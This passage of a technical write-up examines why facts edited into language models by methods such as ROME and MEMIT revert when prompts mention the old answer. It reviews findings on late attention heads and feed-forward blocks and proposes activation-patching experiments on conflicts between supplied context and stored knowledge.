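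Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that old answers often come back after such edits. They call this superficial editing. In their example, an edited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct correctly names the new US president, but answers "Joe Biden" when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" precedes the prompt.

They tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. These are the rates at which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer after edits by ROME and three later methods:

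| Editing method | Summary (%) | Repetition (%) | Question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| PMET | 70.33 | 66.67 | 39.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

Without the opening text, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit produced the new answer every time, and PMET did so in at least 94% of cases. But the rates in the table don't measure how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or another editing method, MEND.

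To locate the cause, they ran the edited model with and without the opening text and copied vectors from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying at the subject's last token mattered in the early layers and mainly lowered the probability of the new answer. Copying at the last position of the prompt mattered in the late layers, where it made the old answer more probable than the new one.

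The lens showed a similar pattern at the subject. In roughly layers 5 to 15, the opening text made the new answer less probable, but it still ranked above the old one. A lower value of s could contribute to this drop, since ROME acts at the same token, but the experiments don't test that.

Xie and colleagues attribute the return of the old answer to late attention heads. They zeroed the heads whose individual outputs gave the old answer a lens probability above 0.1. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer remained more probable on average in all six combinations of model and editing method, so these heads account for only part of the effect.

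The evidence that feed-forward blocks don't promote the old answer is weaker. The researchers found that the old answer was always less probable in a block's output than in its input, when both were read with the lens. But a block can add a little to the score of "Biden" and more to the scores of several unrelated words. Its output would then give "Biden" a low probability, even though adding that output to the stream raised the score of "Biden" relative to that of the new answer. Removing late feed-forward blocks, as the researchers did with attention, would be a better test.

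The late heads may also have copied the old answer, "Biden", from the prompt instead of recalling it from the weights, since all three openings contain it. An opening that named a third politician could distinguish these possibilities. If the model then answered with the third name, the heads would be copying. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes a related effect with supplied facts, where models favour what they learned in training when something in the prompt cues it.

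In either case, a feed-forward block can encode the new answer well at the subject, and the model can still lose it later and output the old one. The edited models also show two of the failures together, with a weaker new answer in the early layers and a stronger old one in the late layers.

### An experiment that would settle the order

Researchers would need pairs of prompts that contain the same supplied fact and question but produce different answers. One prompt might put the question directly after "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and produce "Rome", while the other adds unrelated sentences and produces "Paris". Asking the question on its own would confirm that "Paris" is the stored answer.

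An experiment could also vary the amount of evidence. *Three Regimes* cites one study in which models kept the stored answer in 47% of cases when given a single altered passage, and another in which they kept it in under 3.6% of cases when given 50 to 100 passages. The studies differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that many facts have a level of evidence at which the answer switches.

The main test would repair the early part of the failed run. Researchers would copy vectors from the successful run at the tokens of the supplied fact and at the subject in the question, stopping before the layers where "Paris" takes the lead, and let the later blocks compute as usual. They would then measure the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris", and how much each late block adds to this difference.

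If the repair restores "Rome" and the late blocks now push less towards "Paris", weak grounding came first and helped cause the recall of "Paris". If it restores "Rome" but the late push is as strong as before, the grounding was too weak to outweigh the stored answer but didn't cause its recall. If the early vectors were already as good as in the successful run and only changes to late blocks help, the model overwrote a fact that it had represented well.

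Researchers could measure how much of the repair's effect depends on changes in the late feed-forward outputs by repeating the repair with those outputs frozen at their values from the failed run. Suppose the logit difference is −2 in the failed run and the repair raises it to +3, a gain of 5 points. If the gain is only 1 point with the late outputs frozen, the other 4 points depended on changes in those outputs. To test the claim about feed-forward blocks, researchers would also copy only the early feed-forward outputs, and then only the early attention outputs. If the claim is right, copying the feed-forward outputs should produce most of the gain.

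A reverse test would show whether the override can cause a low SAS. Researchers would take a successful run, leave the early layers unchanged, and add the late push towards "Paris" measured in the failed run. If SAS fell to the level seen in real overrides, a low score could not count as evidence that grounding had failed before the override.

Researchers would have to identify the components separately for each kind of prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues in which heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured stored knowledge could swap roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. A patch chosen on blunt one-sentence prompts might therefore have no effect, or the opposite effect, when the same fact appears in a long document.
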